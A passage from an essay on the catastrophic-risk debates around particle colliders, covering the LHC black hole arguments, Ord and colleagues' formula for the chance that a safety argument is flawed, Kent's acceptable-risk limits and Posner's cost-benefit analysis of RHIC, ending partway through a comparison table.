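In August 2008, a month before the LHC started, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* that a dangerous case remained. He used a theory by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which small black holes radiate much more weakly than Hawking predicted. As a black hole gains mass, its radiation strengthens until the radiation pressure prevents further growth.

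In his example, a trapped black hole grows to about a kilogram within milliseconds. It then radiates 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 12 megatons of TNT every second, about 1,300 times the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior. In a white dwarf, the same kind of black hole would add about one ten-thousandth of the light the star already gives off as it cools. The star would survive and look normal, so its survival could not rule out the danger to the Earth.

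Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied later that month in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*. Larger black holes are colder and radiate less. By the usual formula, one with the radius Plaga assumed, about 10⁻⁷ metres, would emit about a tenth of a microwatt, 10²³ times less than he claimed. They traced the discrepancy to his use of a formula for ordinary space, where a black hole of the mass he assumed would be many orders of magnitude smaller and therefore far hotter. His result contradicted his own starting assumption that the radiation was weaker than usual.

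Plaga answered in a revised version that he had taken his formula from Casadio and Harms's published theory. This explains where the number came from, but not why a black hole with suppressed radiation should radiate more than a normal one of the same size. Casadio, Fabi and Harms (2009), in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario*, also argued against catastrophic growth. Plaga objected that their conclusion holds only if the extra dimension is smaller than about 15 micrometres, whereas experiments at the time excluded only sizes above 44 micrometres.

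Plaga's other objection is harder to dismiss. Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole has at least three times the energy at which gravity becomes strong, because physicists cannot reliably calculate how lighter ones behave. Plaga pointed out that the LHC might still make the lighter ones, and that they might fly straight through a white dwarf if they interacted less with matter than the theory predicts. He wrote that, with two extra dimensions, a weakening of less than a factor of ten could be enough for this to happen. Giddings and Mangano's reply did not address this. The objection would matter only if black holes also failed to evaporate and still lost their charge, so it weakens the white dwarf argument but not the other safety arguments.

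Plaga proposed that CERN raise the collision energy by no more than about a factor of two at a time and check the data for anything dangerous before each increase. CERN did raise the energy in stages, but for engineering reasons, after a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units in September 2008. Collisions began in late 2009 at about 2.4 TeV, and the energy reached 7 TeV in 2010, 8 TeV in 2012 and 13 TeV in 2015.

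### Why the reviewers gave no probability

The Brookhaven panel published bounds on the probability of disaster, but neither Ellis and colleagues nor Giddings and Mangano did. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Without a probability, readers can't compare either assessment with a limit on acceptable risk.

One could calculate a bound from their results. If a white dwarf should have trapped 5,000 black holes, the chance that it trapped none is e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, far smaller than any proposed limit. But this bound holds only if the theory of how black holes form, stop and grow is right. The chance that the theory is wrong must be much larger than e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, and the reviewers did not estimate it. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg later based their criticism of the LHC's safety case on this kind of omission.

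### What years of running add

The LHC's years of operation without disaster are weak evidence that any black holes it makes are harmless. If space has two extra dimensions, a black hole trapped in the Earth in 2010 would need tens of thousands of years or more to consume the planet, so nobody would expect to notice it yet. Those years are evidence against faster disasters, but they add little to the evidence from cosmic rays, which Ellis and colleagues estimated had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth.

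The experiments' own measurements are more informative. By 2016 LHC searches had found no sign of gravity leaking into extra dimensions, and these searches implied that gravity becomes strong only above about 3.5 TeV, according to Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*. If a black hole needs at least three times that energy, as Giddings and Mangano assumed, the lightest would be

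3 × 3.5 TeV = 10.5 TeV.

Sokolov and Pshirkov expected a black hole to capture 50–70% of the energy of the particles that form it. Even if those particles carried all of the LHC's planned 14 TeV, the black hole would capture at most 9.8 TeV. On these figures the LHC cannot make black holes, though this conclusion depends on the factor of three that Plaga disputed.

### Brighter and more powerful colliders

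CERN's 2003 and 2008 reviews covered the LHC as originally planned. CERN has since begun upgrading it to a high-luminosity version with about seven times the collision rate. The white-dwarf argument applies almost unchanged, because it concerns whether dangerous black holes can exist at these energies, regardless of how many the collider would make. Seven times as many collisions would also be a small fraction of the number cosmic rays have caused.

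The proposed Future Circular Collider could eventually collide protons at 100 TeV. The cosmic-ray energy needed to match a collider rises with the square of its collision energy, so it would be about 51 times higher than for the LHC. By the approximate formula Giddings and Mangano used, the number of cosmic rays above a given energy falls with the square of that energy. Cosmic rays with enough energy to match the new collider would therefore be about 51², or 2,600, times rarer than those that match the LHC.

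Sokolov and Pshirkov examined black holes at a 100 TeV collider. They found that Giddings and Mangano's simplified method, which gave every black hole the lowest possible mass, would miss 30–50% of those that the Earth would trap. This does not affect the LHC safety case, which never depended on few black holes being trapped. They reported that they could exclude stable charged black holes at 100 TeV. Neutral ones are harder to exclude, because heavier black holes take more matter to stop and the cosmic rays energetic enough to produce them lose more energy in magnetic fields. They therefore studied neutron stars as well as white dwarfs, and ways of making black holes in space that earlier studies had not considered.

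## What if the safety argument itself is wrong?

In July 2008, two months before the LHC started, Michelangelo Mangano presented his white-dwarf argument at a conference on global catastrophes in Oxford. Johnson reports him saying that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, the chance that one particular white dwarf would have survived was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Toby Ord, who also spoke at the conference, thought that such tiny probabilities left out the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, which was small but far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

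Kent made a similar complaint about the RHIC bounds in 2000, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) expressed it as a formula.

### Adding the chance of a flaw

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors can only mean that this is the probability if their reasoning is sound. Anyone who has to decide whether to go ahead also needs to count the risk in the case where the reasoning is flawed:

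P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

- X is the catastrophe, and P(X) is its full probability.
- A means that the argument is sound, so P(A) is the chance that it is, and P(¬A) is the chance that it contains a serious flaw.
- P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the report.
- P(X | ¬A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

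P(X | ¬A) is usually far below 1, because a faulty argument can have a true conclusion. For example, an arithmetic mistake in an engineer's proof that a bridge will hold does not weaken the bridge.

Ord and colleagues suppose that the report looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. They also suppose that a flaw would still leave the catastrophe very unlikely, again one in a thousand. Then

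P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

Experts who call a catastrophe impossible are setting P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound, to zero. This leaves the risk that the argument is flawed. Bethe called ignition of the atmosphere "simply impossible", but someone could think his physics was very probably right and still give ignition a probability above zero.

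Correcting for the chance that the safety argument is wrong matters only when the reported probability is tiny and the disaster is huge. Adding 0.001 of a percentage point to a 10% risk barely changes it, but adding the same amount to a 0.001% risk doubles it. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, though few people would care about the same extra chance of a house fire.

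The possibility of a mistake in the argument should raise our estimate of the risk, even though the mistake could also have made the report's figure too high. The blogger Scott Alexander explains why in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If the model has a bug, we lose our reason for being so sure and move back towards what we believed before we saw it, perhaps 50%. By the same reasoning, P(X | ¬A) is roughly the probability a sensible person would give to the catastrophe without the argument. Alexander concludes that an argument we trust only 99% can lower a probability by a factor of a hundred at most, however small the number it produces.

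Some tiny probabilities can still be trusted. If a billion people each buy one lottery ticket, each has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning, and a mistake about how the draw works is no more likely to favour one of them than another.

### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about the numbers they put into it. Ord and colleagues thought this left out plain mistakes and failures of the underlying science, so they divided an argument into theory, model and calculation. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers start from a theory of gravity. They then build a model, which includes the asteroid's position and speed and a decision about which other planets to include. Finally, they calculate the path. The argument is sound only if all of these hold up:

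P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. "Adequate" is a weaker word than "true". Newton's theory of gravity is not exactly right, but it is good enough for most asteroids.

Nobody has reliable figures for calculation errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues used figures from hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to calculate correctly. Studies published between 2005 and 2008 implied that about 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. Ord and colleagues assumed that physicists do better, though not by many orders of magnitude, and suggested a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. Software can also introduce errors. A bug in a search routine in Java's standard library went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

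Their example of a bad model is Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb released 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers expected only one, lithium-6, to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, a report on Ord's talk, explains that fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which produced more tritium and more neutrons. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

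The designers worked in the same science and at the same laboratory that had produced LA-602 eight years earlier, and they had a great deal at stake. The bomb released two to four times the energy they had predicted. If LA-602 had underestimated the energy gained by that much, the error would have eliminated its worst-case margin of 1.6, although the first bomb would still have been far too weak to heat enough air.

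Ord and colleagues use Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as an example of a failure of theory. Kelvin calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool to its present state and arrived at 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true figure. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. Ignoring it today would be a modelling error, but in Kelvin's day the theory itself was incomplete. The example is less clear than they suggest, because Kelvin also assumed that heat moves through the Earth's interior only by conduction, as it would through solid rock. The engineer John Perry disputed this assumption in 1895, and many geologists now think it misled Kelvin more than the missing radioactivity did.

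Retractions give a rough idea of how often whole papers fail. A 2007 study of biomedical journals found that they had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only after someone notices a problem. They also concede that physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers. A report on whether a machine could destroy the Earth gets far more attention than an ordinary paper.

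But attention does not always catch mistakes. One of the LHC's own magnets broke apart during a test in 2007 because its designers at Fermilab, an American laboratory, had overlooked what the laboratory's director called "some very simple balance of forces". Johnson notes that four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed the problem.

Johnson suggests a chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 that the LHC safety assessment contains an error. The higher figure is hard to defend. It comes from a 2004 study that found mistakes, mostly from rounding and copying, in about 11% of the statistical results it checked in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Johnson misreports this as mistakes in one article in ten, and rounding mistakes are weak evidence about whether a safety case is badly wrong.

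### Flaws in the reviews

Nobody has found a mistake in LA-602 that understated the danger. Its nitrogen cross-section was wrong, but it was deliberately set too high. LA-602 also admitted that the air might burn in some way it had not analysed, which amounts to saying that P(¬A), the probability that its argument was unsound, was above zero.

Suppose there was a 1-in-100 chance that they had overlooked something important. To keep the total risk within the limit of three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton, P(X | ¬A) would have to be no more than

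0.000003 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000.

Someone could reasonably believe this, because an overlooked reaction would also have had to work at temperatures the bomb could reach, in a volume of air it could heat. But LA-602 came after the test, so Oppenheimer and Groves could not have used it to justify the figure.

Critics did find mistakes in the RHIC papers, and the critics made some too.

| Author and claim | Mistake | Correction |
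|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues: a "comfortable margin of error" | They apparently measured safety from a point where disaster was already probable | Withdrawn in 2000 |
| Dar and colleagues: "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years" | Their bound allowed a high chance of disaster during that time | Kent told them in January 2000 |
| Dar and colleagues: the supernova bound | They left out strangelets that decay before a star can form | Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged the gap in 2000 |
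| Jaffe and colleagues: the survival of the Moon and of space itself | They ignored the observer selection effect | Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005 |
| Kent: the panel's weakest bound | He doubled it by a copying error | Kent, 2015, after Johnson queried it |

Ord and colleagues stress that RHIC had already run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect. They treat the problem as solved, but Kent later argued that part of the solution was wrong.

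The supernova argument has about 30 steps, by Ord and colleagues' count. If each step has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

The supernova bound for RHIC's ten years was 2 in 100 million. For the risk from a flaw to stay below that, P(X | ¬A) would have to be less than

0.00000002 ÷ 0.003 ≈ 0.000007, or about 7 in a million.

This may well be true, given the theoretical reasons for doubting that dangerous strangelets exist. But then such a small number depends largely on those reasons, and the supernova calculation alone cannot justify it.

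None of the mistakes in the table showed that RHIC was dangerous. Each time, physicists repaired the argument or relied on another one, and reached the same conclusion. Johnson sees a similar pattern at CERN as a possible sign of bias. He proposed that courts consider whether the theory behind a safety assurance might be defective, according to MIT Technology Review's *the case of the collider and the great black hole* (2010). But the same history suggests that a flaw in a safety argument seldom means the experiment is dangerous. It therefore supports a fairly high P(¬A) and a low P(X | ¬A), though it cannot show how low.

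### The sum for the LHC

CERN's reviewers published no probability of disaster, so Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable-risk limit. They took the world's population as 6.5 billion and, purely for illustration, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths. The total probability of disaster then has to stay below

1,000 ÷ 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015.

They granted the reviewers a very low chance of a serious flaw, 1 in 10,000. P(X | ¬A) must then be below

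0.00000015 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

"Probing the Improbable" treats 1 in 1,000 as a more realistic chance that the LHC safety argument is flawed. For the overall risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must then be below 0.015%. The paper considers it overly bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument, and finds no plausible set of numbers that meets the limit without one. It concludes that the 2008 safety report should not be the last word, but does not claim that the LHC was likely to cause a disaster.

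The headline in Reason magazine gave 1 in 1,000 as the chance that the LHC would destroy the world, but Ord had used that figure for the chance of a flaw in the safety argument. The magazine later printed a correction giving his overall estimate of the risk as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. For 6.5 billion people, that comes to between 6,500 and 650,000 expected deaths. If Ord started from a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, his estimate implies that P(X | ¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, was between 0.1% and 10%. The hundredfold range reflects how little anyone knew about this quantity.

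### Several arguments at once

A second safety argument reduces the risk if it does not depend on the first. If each such argument has a 1-in-100 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The method can therefore be useful even though no argument is ever certain, which some critics thought made it hopeless.

Two safety arguments give less protection if they share an assumption than if they are independent. If the shared assumption has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being false, both arguments fail together at least that often, about ten times as often as independent arguments would. As Kent had warned, RHIC's cosmic-ray bounds and the theoretical case against strangelets shared an assumption.

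Ord and colleagues thought Giddings and Mangano had handled this possibility well for the LHC, because the collider could be dangerous only if their arguments from evaporation, electric charge and white dwarfs all failed.

The arguments that black holes would evaporate and that they would lose their charge rely on most of the same quantum principles, but here the overlap helps the safety argument. If those principles were wrong in a way that kept black holes from either evaporating or losing their charge, the black holes would stay charged, and the evidence from the Earth's survival would still apply because it covers charged black holes.

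Ord and colleagues also recommended that independent groups repeat the calculations, and that a "red" team try to show that an experiment is dangerous while a "blue" team assesses it as objectively as possible. In 2000 the physicist Francesco Calogero had suggested using two such teams, and in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent tried to do the red team's work alone. Ord and colleagues thought such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

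### The pencil and the tomato sauce

Mangano objected furiously to Ord's talk. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," he said, according to Reason. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, so the method seems to rule out dropping one.

The physicist Sean Carroll makes the same point with a jar of tomato sauce in *Talking About LHC Safety*. He says it would be nuts to eat pasta plain because no careful scientist can be absolutely sure that the jar does not contain a new virus that will kill everyone, even though the pleasure of the sauce is small. He also jokes that invisible aliens may be waiting to destroy the Earth if we fail to switch on the LHC.

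Carroll's joke resembles Ord and colleagues' reply. When nobody can describe a plausible way for an action to end the world, the action is no more likely to end it than inaction is, so the two risks cancel out. The LHC was different because physicists had published theories in which it made black holes, and many physicists hoped to see some. Johnson makes a related complaint about the physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who said there was a minuscule chance that the collider would make dragons that might eat us. Quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance of almost anything, but no critic of the LHC had relied on that.

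This reply works for the pencil example, but people must still decide which dangers are plausible enough to count. Ord told Mangano that the method should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's survival. When *Reason*'s correspondent asked Ord for another example, he could not name one, although his own paper discusses RHIC. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to respond to warnings of disaster, recommends relying on the expertise of those who raise the concern. That would settle the pencil example, but it would help less with the LHC, where most of the experts had ties to CERN.

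### Can the method survive its own test?

Ord and colleagues' argument could be flawed as well. They reply with a deliberately pessimistic calculation. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should simply accept a report's one in a billion. If there is a 10% chance that they are right and the figure should be one in a million, the overall estimate is

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷,

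which is still a hundred times the report's figure. The reply is a good one as far as it goes. It shows that doubts about the method do not bring back the original number, but it takes the one-in-a-million figure for granted, and that figure depends on a guess about P(X | ¬A).

### A guess multiplied by a guess

Brotherton (2009), an astronomer, complained on his blog that the paper contained no physics. He did not believe anyone could assess the chance of error in a calculation that the best people in a field had checked for years, except to say that it was smaller than usual. He thought physicists should keep checking their work instead of multiplying guesses.

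Brotherton went too far when he took the method to imply that any risk below 1 in 1,000 might as well be 1 in 1,000. That ignores P(X | ¬A), as Reason's headline did. His own field provides a good example in the method's favor. In the early 1990s, astronomers calculated a one-in-a-trillion chance that quasars of a certain type could be strong radio sources. Brotherton reported five of them in 1998, and astronomers now know of hundreds. He insisted that the calculation was not a mistake, only based on an assumption that turned out to be wrong. But a wrong assumption is a flaw in the argument, so this distinction makes no difference to the formula.

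His complaint about the guesswork is stronger. The error rates come from medicine and computing, and P(X | ¬A) has no data behind it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* defends using such probabilities on the grounds that experts often have only imprecise and contested judgements to work with, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This is a reasonable defence of making a guess, but it doesn't support any particular guess. Readers can use the 0.15% threshold to see how confident they would need to be, and a physicist who has studied black holes may honestly be that confident.

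Ronald Bailey, a correspondent for Reason magazine, was unpersuaded by Ord because such collisions had already happened trillions of times in nature without disaster. But that argument can also fail, and the physicist Michael Peskin pointed out in a commentary for the American Physical Society that its simple form does fail for neutral black holes.

Like Brotherton, Ord and colleagues wanted more checking, but they wanted much of it done before the machine ran, by a group that included people from outside theoretical physics. They expected CERN to go ahead without that checking.

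## How small would the chance of catastrophe have to be?

Ord and colleagues had to choose their own illustrative limit to judge the LHC because neither Brookhaven nor CERN had stated one. Kent, writing about RHIC in 2003, wrote that nobody seemed ever to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may proceed. He tried to work out a limit from the risks that governments already permit or refuse.

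### The 120 deaths

Kent started from the bound that RHIC's defenders quoted most often, the 2 in 100 million that Dar and colleagues derived from supernovas for the collider's ten-year run. About 6 billion people were alive, so the bound allows up to

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths.

He then asked what the authorities would have done if they had known that RHIC would kill exactly 120 members of the public, for instance through a radiation hazard. He was sure they would have refused permission. He guessed that most people, if asked how many certain deaths they would tolerate for the experiment, would give a number below about ten.

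The comparison rests on the two assumptions that Kent took from risk analysis, that a gamble is no better than its average outcome and that each extra death is at least as bad as the last. Write C(N) for the cost to society of N deaths. Then

cost of the gamble ≥ 0.00000002 × C(6 billion) ≥ 0.00000002 × (6 billion ÷ 120) × C(120) = C(120).

Anyone who accepts both assumptions and would refuse the 120 deaths should refuse a risk known to be 2 in 100 million.

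By the same reasoning, a risk is negligible only if the expected deaths are well below one, which means a probability far below 1 in 6 billion. Only one of the revised strangelet bounds is below 1 in 6 billion: the lunar bound of 2 in 100 billion, which depends on the least cautious assumptions. Even that bound allows 0.12 expected deaths, about the same as a one-in-eight chance of killing one person.

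A risk that each person can ignore may still be too large for an official to impose on all of them. It is understandable, though, that De Rújula thought the multiplication "absurd". Even Kent points out that an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year is also roughly 2 in 100 million, and hardly anyone worries about it.

The weaker point in the argument is the claim that no government would accept 120 deaths. Governments build motorways knowing that people will die on them. But the people who run that risk also use the road, while a collider offers much less to most of the people it might kill. Kent is probably right that a government would refuse, though its refusal might be partly due to the difference between deaths that officials can foresee exactly and deaths that appear only in statistics.

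Some people who discussed the paper with Kent objected that he considered the risk but left out the benefits of the research. He replied that the 120-death test already includes the benefits, because the imaginary officials know what RHIC is for and still say no.

The Oxford blog Practical Ethics calculated how much benefit would offset a given risk. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that switching on the LHC destroys humanity, and otherwise it makes every life slightly better. The gamble breaks even if the average life improves by about one part in a billion, which is worth about two and a half extra seconds to someone who lives 80 years. Added up over everybody alive, that gain equals the loss from the six or seven expected deaths.

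### Nuclear waste as a yardstick

Kent next looked for a limit that a government had already adopted. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required that the risk of serious harm from a disposal site for solid nuclear waste stay below 1 in 100,000 a year. Operators also had to keep looking for ways to reduce the risk until it fell below 1 in a million a year. A separate limit of 1 in a million a year covered unlikely natural events that could expose people to severe doses.

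The limits apply to the people whose homes or habits expose them most, usually between a few and a few hundred. Kent reckoned that a typical accident of this kind would kill fewer than ten people, and took five as a round figure. The population of the world was about 1.2 billion times larger, so a consistent limit on killing everyone would be

0.000001 ÷ 1,200,000,000 ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶,

which he rounded to 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. Since he thinks society should be averse to large gambles, he wanted the risk to be well below even that. The supernova bound, spread evenly over ten years, is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about two million times too high.

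The choice of five deaths matters little. If a typical accident killed 500 people, the limit would be a hundred times looser and RHIC's supernova bound would still fail badly. A more serious difficulty is that the British rule also protects individuals. The risk to each person near the site must be below one in a million a year. If an experiment might destroy the Earth, each person's risk is the probability of catastrophe, so the supernova bound is 500 times smaller than the individual limit. Kent gets his far stricter figure by treating the rule as a limit on how many people may die.

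American regulators also have to decide how small a risk must be. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, notes that the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) often step in when a substance gives one person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. But the EPA accepts lifetime risks of up to 1 in 10,000 for the people most exposed to a contaminated site, and nuclear regulators accepted an added cancer risk of 1.3 in 10,000 from reactor accidents because of the benefits of nuclear power.

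Limits on individual risk work when only a small group faces the full danger. If all 6 billion people faced a one-in-a-million risk of death each year, the expected toll would be 6,000 deaths a year, and it is hard to imagine a regulator licensing a waste site with that toll. Kent's reading is therefore better for a risk to everybody. His exact figure is much less certain, because the Board never said how its rule should scale.

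### Counting people not yet born

The waste calculation counts only people now alive. To include later generations, Kent supposed that humanity has a reasonable chance of lasting as long as the Earth stays habitable, about a billion years. He also supposed that the population stays near 10 billion, that people live about 100 years in conditions no worse than today's, and that nobody settles another planet. The number of lives at stake is then

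10¹⁰ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁷.

That is about 10⁷ times the present population, so he lowered the limit by the same factor, from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year.

He called this calculation crude, and the billion-year figure looks like its most doubtful part. But the conclusion holds under much more pessimistic assumptions. If humanity had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting that long, and otherwise had a negligible future, the expected number of future lives would still be a thousand times the present population, and the limit would be 10⁻¹⁸ a year.

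A stronger objection is that missing generations may not be a loss at all. Kent saw no good reason to value an unknown contemporary above an unknown successor, and he cited the British waste guidelines, which promise people at any future time at least the protection given to people now. But those guidelines concern people who will exist and might be poisoned, so they do not settle whether it is bad for people never to exist. Kent acknowledged this problem and asked who suffers the loss. He answered that both the people who never live and those of us left without successors do, though he conceded that either view runs into difficulties.

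Kent also suggested testing one's opinion by asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone, if the planet stayed fit for life. Someone who says yes must think the future is worth a great deal, because the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same. He did not know which answer most people would give, and thought policy should follow the majority view.

### Compton's limit

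The same arithmetic applies to the three in a million that Buck attributed to Compton. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so the limit comes to

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 ≈ 7,000 expected deaths.

Compton might have approved the test even if he had known it would kill 7,000 people, scattered at random around the world. The war was killing thousands every day, and commanders ordered operations in which they expected as many people to die. But the 7,000 would have included people in neutral countries and others with no stake in the bomb. Compton had also accepted the risk because he feared a German bomb, and Germany surrendered two months before the test.

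If future lives count as Kent counts them, a three-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is an expected loss of 300 billion lives. No wartime operation has a comparable expected loss, so Compton's limit is defensible only if one gives future lives very little weight or thinks humanity's future would have been short anyway.

Even so, the weakest bound in the revised RHIC report, 1 in 100,000, was more than three times Compton's wartime limit. Jaffe and colleagues did not rely on that bound alone, but a physicist who did would have accepted, for a peacetime experiment, odds that Compton reportedly refused.

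### The asteroid test

People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a more lenient standard. They reasoned that humanity already lives with some risk of extinction, so adding a much smaller one should not matter. Kent calls this the argument of dominant risk. Its loosest form compares a new risk with all existing ones, including nuclear war. A stricter form compares it only with natural risks that nobody can avoid, and some people want the new risk to be very small in comparison.

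Large asteroids are the greatest natural danger that scientists can estimate reasonably well. One about 10 kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years, a risk of 10⁻⁸ a year. Humans might survive the impact, so Kent puts the risk of extinction between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about one in a billion a year. With 6 billion people, a risk at that limit means six expected deaths a year.

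A Brookhaven memo of February 2000 discussed whether this test could justify the RHIC bounds. On the figures above, most of the bounds fail the test. The supernova bound is 2 in a billion a year, twice the limit. The tightest of the three revised lunar bounds is well below the limit, but the other two are 200 and 1,000 times too high.

The test is attractive because a risk far below the natural background hardly changes humanity's chance of surviving the century. Kent accepts that many thoughtful people find it persuasive, but he does not. He points out that nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years anyway, yet nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year on the grounds that natural deaths far outnumber the ones it causes. The test also doesn't limit how many experiments can be run, so ten experiments, each just under the line, would together carry nearly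 ten times the permitted risk.

The risk from asteroids is also an odd standard for what people should tolerate, because governments can reduce it. By 2003 scientists were seriously considering ways to protect the Earth. In *The Big One*, the law professor Edward Parson (2007) puts the expected toll from asteroids of all sizes at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, and agrees that governments should spend more on the problem.

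### Posner's price for the world

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who wrote widely on law and economics, took up the benefits directly. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004) he treated RHIC as an investment and asked whether its value to society exceeded the cost of its risk. Parson, who reviewed the book, sets out the sum:

1. Posner valued each life at $50,000. He counted 6 billion deaths and doubled the total to allow for future lives, which gives $600 trillion.
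2. He assumed a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster a year, so the expected cost is $60 million a year.
3. Over ten years, discounted at 3% a year because later costs count for less, that comes to about $500 million.
4. He assumed that RHIC's research was worth $250 million a year. After subtracting the collider's own cost of $1.7 billion, this left a net benefit of $400 million.
5. Subtracting the cost of the risk turns the gain into a loss of $100 million.

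Posner's calculation implies an acceptable-risk limit, although he did not present it that way. RHIC would break even if the risk cost $400 million, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of about 8 in 100 million a year. This limit is about 80 times looser than the one from the asteroid test.

Posner's probability came from the two groups' upper bounds. He seems to have averaged the lunar calculation's 1 in 5 million a year and the supernova calculation's 1 in 500 million a year, which gives almost exactly 1 in 10 million. He therefore treated a bound as a best estimate, and counted against RHIC a risk that may be zero. Parson says the Brookhaven figure should have been 1 in 500,000 a year, but the panel's revised bound of 2 in a million covers ten years, so Posner's yearly figure of 1 in 5 million was right.

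Hemel also misreads the period in *The End of the World As We Know It?*, a review in the *Harvard Crimson*. The review treats 1 in 10 million as the risk for the whole decade, which gives 600 expected deaths, or 60 a year. Posner's $100 million loss estimate makes sense only if the risk is per year, or 600 expected deaths annually. On Hemel's reading, the risk would have cost only about $50 million, and RHIC would have passed.

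The oddest part of Posner's calculation is the value he puts on a life. In rich countries, economists usually value a life at several million dollars, based on what people pay to reduce small risks or accept to take them. Posner cut this about a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, because people tend to ignore such small chances. Hemel finds this intuitive, since everyone eventually stops paying for slightly better seat belts. Parson argues more convincingly that people pay less to remove a smaller risk because there is less of it to remove, which is no reason to lower the price per unit of risk. With conventional values, the cost of the strangelet risk would be 40 to 100 times as high, between $20 billion and $50 billion, and the collider would fail the cost-benefit test by a very wide margin.

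Changing other assumptions reverses the result just as easily. If the research is worth $200 million a year instead of $250 million, RHIC is not worth building even without any risk. If the probability of catastrophe is set at the supernova bound, the risk costs only $10 million, and at the tightest lunar bound it costs $10,000. Posner suspected that the benefits were close to zero. Johnson quotes him arguing in 2006 that if nobody can say what such research does for society, even a slight risk of global catastrophe is a compelling reason to stop funding it.

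Parson concluded that people would mostly use calculations like these to justify decisions they had already made for other reasons. He thought the real disagreement was between people who value prudence and restraint and people who value the pursuit of knowledge. Still, anyone who uses Posner's method has to state what the experiment is worth, which the physicists never did in their reviews.

### The physics figures compared

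The table lists the probabilities of catastrophe given for the three experiments, leaving out later misquotations of Compton's number. Expected deaths assume a world population of 2.3 billion for the 1945 test, 6 billion for RHIC and general collider figures, and 6.5 billion for the LHC. Where a probability is an upper bound, the number of deaths is too. The table omits CERN's reviewers because they published no probability.

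| Figure | Probability | Kind | Period | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1945 test** | | | | |
| Compton, as Buck reported him | 3 in a million | limit | one test | 7,000 |
| Buck's "slightly less" | just under 3 in a million | estimate, no known calculation | one test | just under 7,000 |
| Fermi's reported remark | 1 in 10 | estimate, probably a joke | one test | 230 million |
| **RHIC** | | | | |
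| Jaffe and colleagues, vacuum decay | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ (iron); 2 × 10⁻²⁶ (gold-like nuclei) | bounds | ten years | about 10⁻²⁶; about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Jaffe and colleagues, strangelets, October 1999 | 2 in 10 billion; 2 in 100,000; 1 in 10,000 | bounds, since revised | ten years | 1.2; 120,000; 600,000 |
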